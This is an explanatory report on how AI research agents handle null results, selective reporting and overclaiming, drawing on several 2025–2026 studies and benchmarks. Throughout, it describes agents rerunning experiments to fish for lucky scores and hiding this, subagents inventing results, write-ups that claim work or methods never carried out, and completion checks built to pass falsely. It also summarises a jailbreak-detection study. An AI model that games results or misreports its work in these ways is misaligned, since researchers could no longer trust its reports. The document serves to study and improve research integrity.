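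A noisy judge makes real effects look smaller, which hides them in an ordinary test and makes equivalence too easy to show. With a judge as noisy as the MASK one, a true ten-point drop measures as about seven points, so the team has to exclude a measured drop of seven to rule out a true drop of ten. The interval that reaches +8 doesn't do that, but with 1,000 questions and five seeds per recipe, it would reach only +6.6, which is low enough.

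#### Choosing the margin

The result depends on the margin, so the locked plan should state the margin and the reason for choosing it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of five percentage points to compare its top-scoring models, because the gap between those models and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It also reported the results at three and seven points. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compared ways of routing text within a language model, found that 5 of 10 pairs of designs were equivalent at its strictest margin and all 10 were at the next strictest.

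An assistant that picks the equivalence margin after seeing the data can always find one wide enough to support a claim of equivalence. It can still report which effects the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* does this, presenting its after-the-fact margins as exclusion bounds rather than claims of equivalence. Where a bound is too wide to be useful, the paper calls the result inconclusive rather than null.

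Even a successful equivalence test doesn't show that the effect is zero. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two models on a five-point scale. The difference was 0.115 points, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval lies inside the chosen margin of 0.25, so the models are equivalent by that standard. But its lower end is just above zero, so there may well be a small difference.

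### Two agents that settled for negative results

Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave two research agents six days to work on open questions, and both wrote papers reporting largely negative results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* calls these experiments shadow evaluations. An agent gets the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same problem, grade its work.

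The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One, by a group including David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI, examined whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. This matters for safety because a persona can affect how likely a model is to cheat or take unapproved actions. The other, by a group including Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, sought a method for raising an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The method had to use a property specific to that kind of model.

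The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had $3,000 of API credit, separate credit for GPUs, and access to the web. It could start subagents, including one that reviewed the finished paper without seeing anything else. The researchers extended the original five-day deadline by a day.

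The original authors rejected both papers. Africa gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, and Nguyen gave the other paper 1 out of 6. Before the runs, the median estimate among twelve of the collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept.

#### What the agents did well

Of the 11 collaborators who predicted specific events, 7 expected an agent to fish for significant results or report them selectively. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Both agents started with more marketable claims, but dropped them and reported negative results when the tests failed.

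When a replication in the tabular study seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and each time the coordinating agent caught the problem before it reached the final draft. The researchers had told it to double-check the subagents' work, so these five cases are as much evidence that the instruction was useful as that the model is reliable. Nguyen, who gave the lowest possible score, praised the paper's honesty and its full account of its limitations.

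#### What the negative results were worth

The agents had rejected their best ideas on weak evidence. Both reviewers thought the early hypotheses were reasonable and close to ones they had tried themselves. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated, and treated each failure as final. Because the agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, they lost their best ideas first. An assistant that tried each new recipe in the deception experiment on 50 questions would make the same mistake, discarding about 79% of the recipes that actually lower deception by ten points.

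The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. It dropped its main positive claim, that trained traits carry over to behaviours outside the training, after an early test gave a null result. It then used far more computing power to test the negative claim, repeating the experiment on models of several sizes. Testing more models doesn't help if the original set-up was too weak to produce the effect. Africa thought the agent failed to produce any harmful behaviour largely because its training datasets were small. Such behaviour is hard to produce even in good conditions.

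The tabular agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed direction again, and argued that no detector of the required kind could exist. Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap" and compared it to a proof by example. Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the narrow null result was probably right, but the general claim did not follow from it. Even if the six approaches had been a random sample of all possible detectors and every test had been conclusive, six failures would be compatible with up to 39% of detectors working (at 95% confidence).

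The agent's own reviewer had pointed this out, writing in its last review of the tabular paper that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". In about fifteen rounds of revision, the internal reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could describe the papers as honest. Africa found the resulting writing so "dense and heavily hedged" that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

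A caveat such as "we tested only six signals" is accurate but doesn't make the test any stronger. Both agents could have afforded better tests, since each finished with more than half of its API credit unspent. When a reviewer objects that a null result comes from too little data, the harness could require the agent to run a larger test, and accept a caveat only if the agent explains why it can't.

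Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about whether settling early on a negative result counted as gaming the task. Some thought it was similar to gaming. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not abstain, so a negative result was a way to finish. The others did not count it as gaming, because the agents had not deceived anyone. The logs are compatible with both views, since an agent can report every failed test truthfully and still stop testing too soon.

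#### How far the finding goes

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. A bug in the harness also forced 14 restarts in the tabular run and 5 in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. To check whether the harness caused the problems, the researchers repeated the tabular task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This agent registered its hypotheses, found real data to work with and reported a negative result, but again ran tests that were too small. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

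Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate about AI self-improvement, and say they want people who disagree with them on future evaluation teams. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review published a month later, already lists the experiments among dated tests on older models. Stronger models have come out since, so the two scores are poor evidence of what the best agents can do now. The logs are still useful as detailed examples of how an honest agent can reach an unsupported negative claim.

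### When the experiment never tested the hypothesis

A null result can also come from an experiment that could not have found the effect at any sample size. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents write a machine learning paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments, using models from 2025. Three attempts failed, each in a way that a careless writer could report as a negative finding.

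In one case, the agent was supposed to build players for the card game Hanabi that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It kept going back to an outdated software library and wrote simplified code that it described as a prototype. The hypothesis was never tested, so the correct log entry is "not tested".

Another attempt combined a planning method with a model of an unpredictable world. The agent tested it on FrozenLake, a simple game in which a character crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. Both the new method and the baseline almost never failed, which left little room for improvement. The deception experiment would have the same problem if the old recipe's model lied on only 1% of the questions. The agent also used only one seed and replaced the planning method with a simpler one when training took too long.

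In the third failure, the agent changed how a model learned from images and reported that the hypothesis was validated because the new version matched the baseline, but both versions were broken. The agent had accidentally set all the baseline's rewards to zero when rewriting it, so it performed 95% below published results. Another line of code stopped the new training signal from reaching the part of the model it was meant to change. Two broken systems can easily pass an equivalence test because both may score close to zero.

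A separate evaluation agent caught the problems in the last two attempts. It wrote that the image experiment had "failed to create the necessary conditions for a valid test". Trehan and Chopra attribute the earlier false reports of success to agents relying on summary files instead of the raw logs.

The usual safeguard for a null result is a positive control, a comparison in which the experiment should find a difference. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included one. Its main designs were equivalent within 0.03 on the measure of prediction error, but a different kind of design did better by 0.033, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The measure could therefore detect differences of about the size the equivalence tests had to rule out.

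In the deception experiment, the assistant can check the scoring by taking the old model's 500 saved answers and replacing 50 of the deceptive ones with honest ones. The measured deception rate should then drop by about ten points, or about seven if the judge is as noisy as the one above. To check the training, the assistant can confirm that the new examples reached the model and that the model now handles them correctly. It should also compare the old recipe's deception rate with the 30% the team has seen before. If a check fails, the run is invalid and the team should not count it as evidence against the recipe.

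### Studying why a method failed

Trehan and Chopra's fourth attempt produced a published paper about a failed method. The agents had proposed using semantic entropy to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. In theory, a jailbreak would make the model refuse in some answers and comply in others, so its answers would vary more than usual.

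The agents first hypothesized that this detector would beat a simpler measure of consistency by at least 0.1 on AUROC. This score is the probability that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector failed, and the agent responsible for revisions changed the question from whether the method works to why it doesn't.

The explanation was that well-trained models tend to refuse in nearly the same words every time, and the detector classifies prompts with such uniform answers as safe. In the final experiments, it missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts, and the agents attributed 73% to 97% of those misses to repetitive answers. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper along with 47 others from 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers gave it 4, 6 and 4 out of 6. A human reviewer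 also gave it 4, saying it had found a clear and reproducible way for the method to fail but wishing it had also explored alternatives.

People had to tone down the first draft, which emphasised the positive and claimed to be the first comprehensive assessment of its kind. The agents also had not noticed that some of their output was degenerate until a person intervened. The published abstract instead describes the original idea, reports that it failed, and limits the conclusion to the version of semantic entropy that the agents tested.

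Changing the question like this is legitimate if readers can see that it happened. The failed prediction has to stay in the report with its numbers, and the new explanation has to be labeled as one the agent thought of after seeing the failure. The first result must also be strong enough to justify abandoning the original idea. A detector that misses at least 85% of its targets clearly doesn't work as built. A result of 14 deceptive answers against 15 would not justify a paper on why the new recipe fails, because the recipe may not have failed.

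The new hypotheses then need tests that they could fail, preferably on new data. One hypothesis on the agents' revised list was that semantic entropy would do worse than simple baselines on JailbreakBench, the collection of prompts on which it had just failed. That mostly restates a known result, and researchers should label it exploratory. Another was that the failure would also occur on a different collection, HarmBench, which is a real prediction if nobody had looked at those results yet. A third was that repetitive answers would account for more than 80% of the misses. The reported range starts at 73%, so this prediction failed in at least one setting, and researchers should report that failure even though the explanation held up in general.

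The tabular agent also turned a failed method into a negative paper, but its claim was much broader. Trehan and Chopra's agents said that one version of one method fails and gave evidence of the mechanism. The tabular agent said that a whole class of methods cannot work, based on evidence that a few of them had failed. To support that claim, it would have needed a reason that applies to every method in the class.

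Suppose a large test of the new recipe finds no drop. The assistant then notices that the pressure comes from the user in all the new training examples, but from the system prompt in most of the test questions. The recipe may have failed because it trains against the wrong kind of pressure. That is a good hypothesis, but any pattern found after the fact needs a new test, in this case on fresh questions with both kinds of pressure. The report can then present the original null and the follow-up as two results, each with its own plan.

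### A template for a null report

A useful null report includes both the result and the effects the test could have detected. The table uses the same template for the 50-question test and a larger one with 1,000 questions and five seeds per recipe. The larger test's figures allow for a standard deviation of three points between seeds.

| Field | Small test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sought | A fall in deception from 30% to 20% | The same |
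| Result | 15 of 50 against 14 of 50 | 30% against 28%, averaged over five models per recipe |
| Power for the effect sought | 21% at best | 96% with a perfect judge |
| 95% interval for the drop | −16 to +20 points, before allowing for seeds | −3.4 to +7.4 points |
| Equivalence test, with a ten-point margin set in advance | Fails; the 90% interval is −13 to +17 | Passes; the 90% interval is −2.6 to +6.6 |
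| Checks that the code worked | Old recipe close to its usual 30%; no planted drop tried | Old recipe close to its usual 30%; planted drop recovered; new examples confirmed in the training data |
| Departures from the plan | Stopped at 50 questions instead of 500 | None |
| What remains possible | A large benefit, a large harm or no effect | A drop of up to about seven points, or nine with a judge as noisy as the MASK one; a benefit under other kinds of pressure |
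| Sentence for the summary | "The test was too small to show whether the recipe works." | "The recipe does not lower deception by ten points on these questions, but a smaller benefit is possible." |

The assistant should fill in the first row, the power and the margin from the locked plan, and the harness can calculate the intervals from the saved answers. The last row matters most if others will read only the summary. If the assistant writes "no effect" there for both tests, readers will give both tests the same weight.

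The completed table should also go into the notes that agents read before choosing their next experiment. Such notes made the Amazon agents less likely to repeat failed experiments, but if the entry is only "new recipe: failed", agents may never retry an idea that 50 questions were too few to test. With the power and the interval recorded, the next agent can see that the small test is worth repeating and that the larger one probably isn't, unless a drop of less than seven points would be useful.

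## Disclosing every attempt, not only the best one

Repeating a weak test is good practice, provided the report mentions every repeat. Suppose the assistant trains a model with the new recipe on 20 seeds and reports only the best run, in which the model gave deceptive answers to 24% of the questions. That run is in the log, and anyone who scores its answers again will get 24%. But if the other 19 runs averaged 30%, about the same as without the recipe, then the recipe probably does nothing, and a reader of the report can't tell. An invented figure would be easier to catch, because nobody could find a run that produced it.

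The time each experiment took used to limit selective reporting. A researcher who needs a month for each experiment can hide only a few failures a year, while an agent can start 20 runs overnight. Selective reporting doesn't require a dishonest agent. If 20 agents each try one variant and only the one with a significant result writes a report, that agent may describe its own work completely while the other 19 attempts go unreported.

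### How far luck carries the best run

The best of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. So if 20 runs are equally good and their scores vary by seed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best one will look about 2.8 points better than it is. The last column below covers a related problem, in which an agent runs several independent significance tests on recipes that have no effect.

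| Attempts | Lead of the best run, in standard deviations | Apparent gain with seed noise of 1.5 points | Chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 14% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.1 | 34% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 | 99% |

The apparent gain from picking the best attempt grows slowly with the number of attempts but in direct proportion to the noise. With the three-point seed noise assumed for the deception experiment, the best of 20 runs would show a drop of 5.6 points. That would pass the plan's five-point cutoff if the plan didn't require an average over three named seeds. The problem is worse with small tests. If an assistant tried 20 useless recipes, each on a different set of 50 questions, the best would appear to lower deception by about 12 points, even if all 20 models had the same true rate.

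About half of the false positives in the last column would make a recipe look harmful, and nobody would present those as successes, so the chance of at least one false improvement in 20 tests is about 40%. The tests are also seldom independent, because an assistant usually compares every new recipe with the same baseline run. If that run happened to come out at 34% instead of 30%, several useless recipes could look good at once, and their agreement would not be evidence that they work.

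### Rerunning until something works

Two agents did this in InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can discover a machine learning method as good as one in a recent paper it has not seen. That test covers general AI research, but Chen and colleagues found the same behavior in alignment work, where reruns made up most of the cheating attempts.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong baseline to beat and no internet access. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which could produce a better score by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote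 that it was repeating the training "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Fable 5 disclosed this briefly in its write-up, and for only some of the metrics, while Sol did not disclose it at all. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", and that they can't tell how far the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Either way, the researchers had to check every result themselves, which reduces the benefit of having an agent do the work.

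*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. This inflates scores more than picking the single run with the best average. Suppose there are four datasets, each with independent noise of 1.5 points. The average over the four has a noise of only 0.75 points, so choosing the best of 20 runs by its average adds about 1.4 points to that average. Choosing the best run for each dataset adds about 2.8, and there may be no single model that achieves all four scores.

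Little of the claimed progress held up. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers counted only the part of the method that followed the rules and compared scores at similar training times, because the method also slowed training. This drop therefore doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. InnovationEval has so far used one target paper, and both agents have successors, so it is better evidence that capable agents do this than of how often they do it.

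### Selection built into the system

Developers built some older research agents to select experiments by their test scores. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each runs many experiments and automatically picks the most promising one to develop or report. The selection step had access to the test scores, which researchers are not supposed to use until the final evaluation.

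To find out whether the scores affected the choice, Luo and colleagues invented a task that no model could have memorised, in which a program learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. They collected 20 projects and took five experiments from each, chosen so that one was best on the training, validation and test data, another was second on all three, and so on. Then they made a copy of each set and reversed only the test scores. A selector that ignored the test scores would make the same choices from both versions. Each system chose 200 times per version:

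| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst of five | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst experiment until that experiment had the best test score, and then chose it about half the time. Some of this might be sensible caution, since a model that does well on validation data but badly on test data may have a bug, and a careful researcher would also hesitate to choose it. But once a test score has helped to choose an experiment, it no longer measures how well that experiment would do on new data. This particular fault is easy to fix, because the harness can withhold test scores from whatever chooses the experiment.

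Agent Laboratory's choices also depended on the order in which options were listed. When choosing four benchmarks from a list of 20, it took the first four 82.4% of the time. When given two equally valid metrics, it reported only the first one in all 20 runs with one ordering, but reported both in 17 of 20 runs when the order was reversed. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy benchmarks, which make results look better, more often when it could see how well previous methods had done on each. They made up 47.1% of its choices in that case, compared with 18.0% when it saw no earlier results.

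In another test, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some of the data so that an accuracy well above 80% (or 70%, with more wrong labels) would be suspicious. The AI Scientist v2 reported more than 97% in four of 20 runs. It had sometimes used a subset of the data or generated its own, though it had not trained on the test data. It did not always disclose these changes in the finished papers.

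#### What an auditor can find

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an LLM judge could detect such faults. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and planted the fault by hand where it was rare. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited each project once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code added. It was right 51.4% of the time from the papers alone, about as good as guessing, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code.

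With the logs, the auditor caught 67% of the projects that had selected their results after the fact, up from 32% without them. The share of innocent projects it flagged barely changed, from 25% to 27%. An accusation from this auditor would still be weak evidence. If one project in five had selected its results, about 62% of the projects the auditor flagged would be innocent. A newer model would probably do better. The simplest check needs only a script that counts the scored runs in the log and compares the total with the number in the report.

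### Reporting the count and retesting the winner

The easiest remedy is to report the number of runs, the average and spread of their scores, and the rule for choosing which run to present. This takes very little work if the log is complete, though the team has to decide what counts as an attempt. A reasonable rule is to count every run whose score the agent could have seen, including pilots. Runs that crashed before producing a score belong on a separate line because nobody could have selected them for their results, but frequent crashes are also a finding about the recipe.

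If a team runs the same recipe 20 times, it doesn't need to pick a winner. The report should give the average and mention the best run, if at all, as an example of the spread. If the 20 runs test different recipes, the team has to choose one and then measure it again.

The assistant can retest the best model on new questions or retrain it with new seeds, but these checks measure different things. Suppose 20 models have an average deception rate of 30%. Their true rates have a standard deviation of three points, and measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of two points. The best model's measured rate will be about 23.3%. On new questions, its rate will be about 25.3%, because the first result was partly luck but the model is also less deceptive than most of the others. If the models differed only in their seeds, retraining the winning recipe with new seeds will bring the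 rate back to 30%.

A company that wants to deploy that particular model can rely on the 25.3%, at least for this measure. A team claiming that the recipe works needs the new seeds and should leave the original run out of the new average. Averaging three new runs at 30% with the old 23.3% would give 28.3%, and most of the apparent benefit would come from the selection.

Three more training runs after 20 add 15% to the training compute, and their average still has a standard error of about two points, so a small real benefit could go unnoticed. More reruns are practical when training is quick. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* covers a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, and it reports scores from running each agent's solution 200 times. Averaging 200 runs cuts the noise by a factor of 14 compared with a single run. For a model that takes 15 hours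 to train, 200 runs would take 125 days on one machine.

A fresh test set takes less computing time but more human effort. Somebody has to write several hundred questions, check them and keep them where the agent can't read them. The team can use the set only once, because an agent that has seen its score can tune to the set.

### Correcting for the number of tests

When an agent tests 20 recipes for significance, the usual correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each recipe then has to reach p < 0.0025 instead of p < 0.05, which keeps the chance of any false positive among the 20 below 5%. Luo and colleagues applied this correction to their four comparisons of auditing with and without logs, and all four remained significant.

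The correction reduces statistical power. With 290 questions per arm, the chance of detecting a real fall from 30% to 20% drops from 80% to 41%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 550 questions per arm. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated, for example when 20 recipes are small variations on one idea. For a first search, a team may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the results it declares significant, and then retest those results. A team that named one main comparison in its locked plan doesn't need to correct that comparison for the exploratory ones, as long as it labels them as such.

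Every correction depends on an honest count of the tests. If the agent ran 20 tests and disclosed only five, the team would use a threshold of 0.01, and the real chance of at least one false positive would be 18%.

### Running every defensible analysis

An assistant can also choose among analyses of a single set of runs. The alternative is a multiverse analysis, in which the team does every defensible analysis and reports them all. This used to take more labour than most teams could spare.

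In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) first tested whether AI analysts would converge on the best method. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the US stock market, and six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The agents disagreed, mostly because of a few choices. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year, and 95% of the variation came from whether the agent had counted dollars or shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most 0.25 points.

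Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed it sharply, but largely because the agents copied those reports. So agreement between agents that have read each other's work is poor evidence that they have found the right method.

Gao and Xiao then built a system that uses the disagreement. One agent lists the choices an analysis involves, such as which control variables to include. A second agent removes the indefensible options before anyone sees an estimate. A third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth has to approve the code before anyone can read the results. The system reports how many of the valid analyses keep the original direction of the effect, and how many are also statistically significant.

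They applied it to ten published studies in information systems, finance and economics, producing 1,755 estimates. The system reproduced the original results of all ten. In nine of the studies, at least 64% of the valid analyses agreed with the published direction (counting the stronger result where a study had two). In eight of the ten, however, fewer than half of the valid analyses both agreed with the published direction and were statistically significant, including two studies in which none did. Five of the papers described a result as robust when their own data did not support this. Each assessment took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars.

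These percentages are not probabilities that a finding is true, because they depend on which choices the first agent lists and which the second accepts. The trading agents also considered a narrower range of methods than human teams given a similar task. A cautious method can miss a real effect in a small dataset. The most useful output is often the specific choice that overturns the conclusion, which the published papers had mostly left out.

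In the deception experiment, three ways of treating garbled replies, two ways of treating evasive ones, two judges and two significance tests make 24 analyses. The second agent should strike out the eight that drop garbled replies, because the recipe may change how many replies are garbled. Gao and Xiao's system rejected one paper's main sample for a similar reason. The other 16 need only the saved answers and some extra grading. But they all use the same trained models, so if the training seeds happened to favor the recipe, all 16 could show a benefit that the recipe doesn't have.

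Choices made during training take far more compute to explore. Five two-way choices, such as a longer or shorter training run, give 32 versions of the new recipe, and three seeds for each would mean training 96 models. A team without enough compute for this can vary one choice at a time, which takes six versions and 18 models, but it will miss cases where two choices matter only in combination.

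## Overclaiming: when the write-up says more than the work

A team overclaims when its write-up describes more work than it did, and this can happen even if it reports every run. Suppose the assistant trains six models, reports all six deception rates, and writes that two judges scored every answer, when the second judge scored only the first 100 answers from each model. The rates are correct, but readers will trust the comparison more than they should.

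### Four forms of overclaiming

The clearest form of overclaiming is reporting work that never happened. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* covers 800 research runs, in which eight combinations of model and harness each attempted 100 tasks. In one run, deepseek-v4-pro compared two historical texts on heredity and environment. It reported cataloguing 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other as a robustness check. The run's code contains no such catalogue, only about twenty features that the agent had scored itself. An LLM judge that didn't compare the report with the code gave the run full marks.

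An agent can also do real work but describe a method it didn't use. In a study of gravitational waves, Gemini 3.5 Flash reported an advanced second-order calculation of the energy the waves carry away. But the code used a short formula the agent had written by hand, and the main conclusion depended on the numbers in that formula. The deception experiment would have the same problem if the assistant described a MASK-style comparison of pressured and neutral answers, but the script only searched the replies for certain phrases.

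Sometimes a write-up describes the method correctly but draws a broader conclusion than the test supports. One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for predicting how much heating and cooling a building needs. Its abstract opened with the finding that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The arithmetic was right, but the network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent had noted that such networks usually explain more than 60%. The agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in its own review section but left it in the abstract.

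The last form of overclaiming is declaring success on partial checks. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that the experiments were complete, but took the list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on this program in its later reviews. A program that took its list from the locked plan would have found the missing runs.

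Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs by hand. In 58 of them, an agent had treated a limited check as proof of something larger or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

### 135 papers on open problems

*Into the Unknown*, published in October 2026, tests whether agents can carry out a scientist's research idea and report the work honestly. Lee and colleagues recruited ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 ideas that followed up on their own papers and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. The ideas came from quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and related fields. For each idea, a scientist set out the conditions a successful paper would have to meet.

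Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. They received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, including a rule that every number must trace to an entry in the logs. They had internet access and no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, the harness relaunched it to review its own work, for up to five rounds.

An LLM judge based on GPT-6 Astra then examined each paper along with the code and logs. It checked whether the paper was honest about the work, whether the submission was complete, and whether the science met the scientist's standard. None of the 135 papers passed all three parts, and 114 failed the integrity check:

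| Agent | Papers meeting every integrity criterion, out of 15 | Papers meeting at least 90% of them | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
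| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

In the first column, a paper passes only if it meets every criterion. The judge graded each paper four times, and a criterion counted as met only if the judge marked it as met at least three times. Papers had about 18 integrity criteria on average. An agent that met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would still fail on about 60% of its papers. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of the criteria, and only 4 of its papers passed.

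There is a case for strictness, because a single false sentence about a control can undo a result. But Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers "not honest", which is stronger than the rule justifies, since a paper also fails if it reports ten seeds when the agent ran nine.

The strict rule doesn't explain why the six lowest-ranked agents did badly. Lowering the bar to 90% lets through ten more papers, all from the three leading agents, while the other six failed a third or more of the criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than Claude Opus 5, so newer models may be improving quickly. Some of the differences between agents may come from the software around the models, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed that one of the harness's completion checks much more often failed to run for some Claude agents than for others.

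Giving an agent more time doesn't seem to help. Papers that passed took a median of 2.3 hours and papers that failed took 9.2, but this is because the slower agents were mostly the weaker ones. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for the agent and the task, run length made no detectable difference.

Lee and colleagues also found that the judge and the scientists agreed on all 41 points the scientists raised about whether a paper had achieved its scientific goal. This is good evidence for the judge's scientific verdicts but little evidence for its integrity verdicts, because the scientists were reviewing the papers as science, not checking them against the code and logs.

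### What the papers got wrong

A failed paper could contain invented data or one wrong setting, and the count of 114 treats them alike. Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to the same judgments and counted each integrity criterion separately. Of 2,376 checks, 469 failed, or about one in five:

| What the judge checked | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| The code and the paper agree | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
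| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| The baselines are honest | 8% |
| The agent did not report results selectively | 5% |
| No hard-coded values stand in for results | 1% |

These figures are shares of checks. Of the 135 papers, Lee and colleagues found 90 with a mismatch between paper and code, 85 with numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 with false claims of completed work. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results.

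In most of these failures, the agent did something close to what it described. One paper claimed 400 training epochs, but the logs show 320. In another, the agent claimed an "identical schedule" for conditions it had trained on different ones. The judge would fail both, but they are not equally serious. Training for 320 epochs instead of 400 may change a result very little. A false claim of identical training can invalidate a comparison, because the difference in training may explain the difference in scores. A team that uses such a checklist should record how each failure affects the main conclusion, as well as the number of failures.

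The low rate for hard-coded values suggests that invention was rare, and people who labelled individual numbers from these papers by hand reached a similar conclusion. The 5% rate for selective reporting is harder to trust, because a judge can detect selection only by recognising that runs are missing from the paper. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested missed a third of such cases even with access to the logs.

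### A second judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a second judge, based on Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers using the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 papers on integrity, where the original judge had passed 6. The two agreed on 22 papers. Of the eight they disagreed on, the second judge passed seven and the original judge passed one.

If those proportions held across the whole benchmark, about 85 papers would fail instead of 114. This estimate is rough because the sample included only 24 papers that the original judge had failed, so sampling error alone could put the number anywhere from about 60 to 100. Nobody has settled which judge was right where they disagreed, so 85 is not a correction of 114. The difference does show that the 84% failure rate depends on the judge as well as the papers.

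Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the second judge graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. Lee and colleagues had a judge based on the same model grade 52 papers four times each, and it gave the same integrity verdict every time for only 69% of them, compared with 87% for the GPT-6 Astra judge. When a paper must pass every criterion, one changed answer can reverse its verdict.

The ranking of agents looks more dependable than the pass rate. GPT-6 Astra was both the official judge and the best-scoring agent, so it may have favoured its own work. But the judge from Anthropic also found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, failing them on 1.3% of criteria, compared with 8.1% for Anthropic's own agents and 23.9% for agents with open-weight models. Relative to the official judge, the Anthropic judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though that could be chance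 in a sample this small.

### Three other counts

Human checkers found fewer failures in an earlier set of papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, built a simple harness called ResearchArena and had three agents write 117 papers on 13 topics in computer science. Two of the researchers checked every paper against its code and results. The reported results or settings didn't match the files in 5% of the papers by Codex (running GPT-5.4), 31% of those by Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and 77% of those by Kimi Code (running Kimi K2.5). In total, 44 papers (38%) had such a mismatch. The rates for citations that didn't exist or had the wrong details were 8%, 36% and 72%, in the same order.

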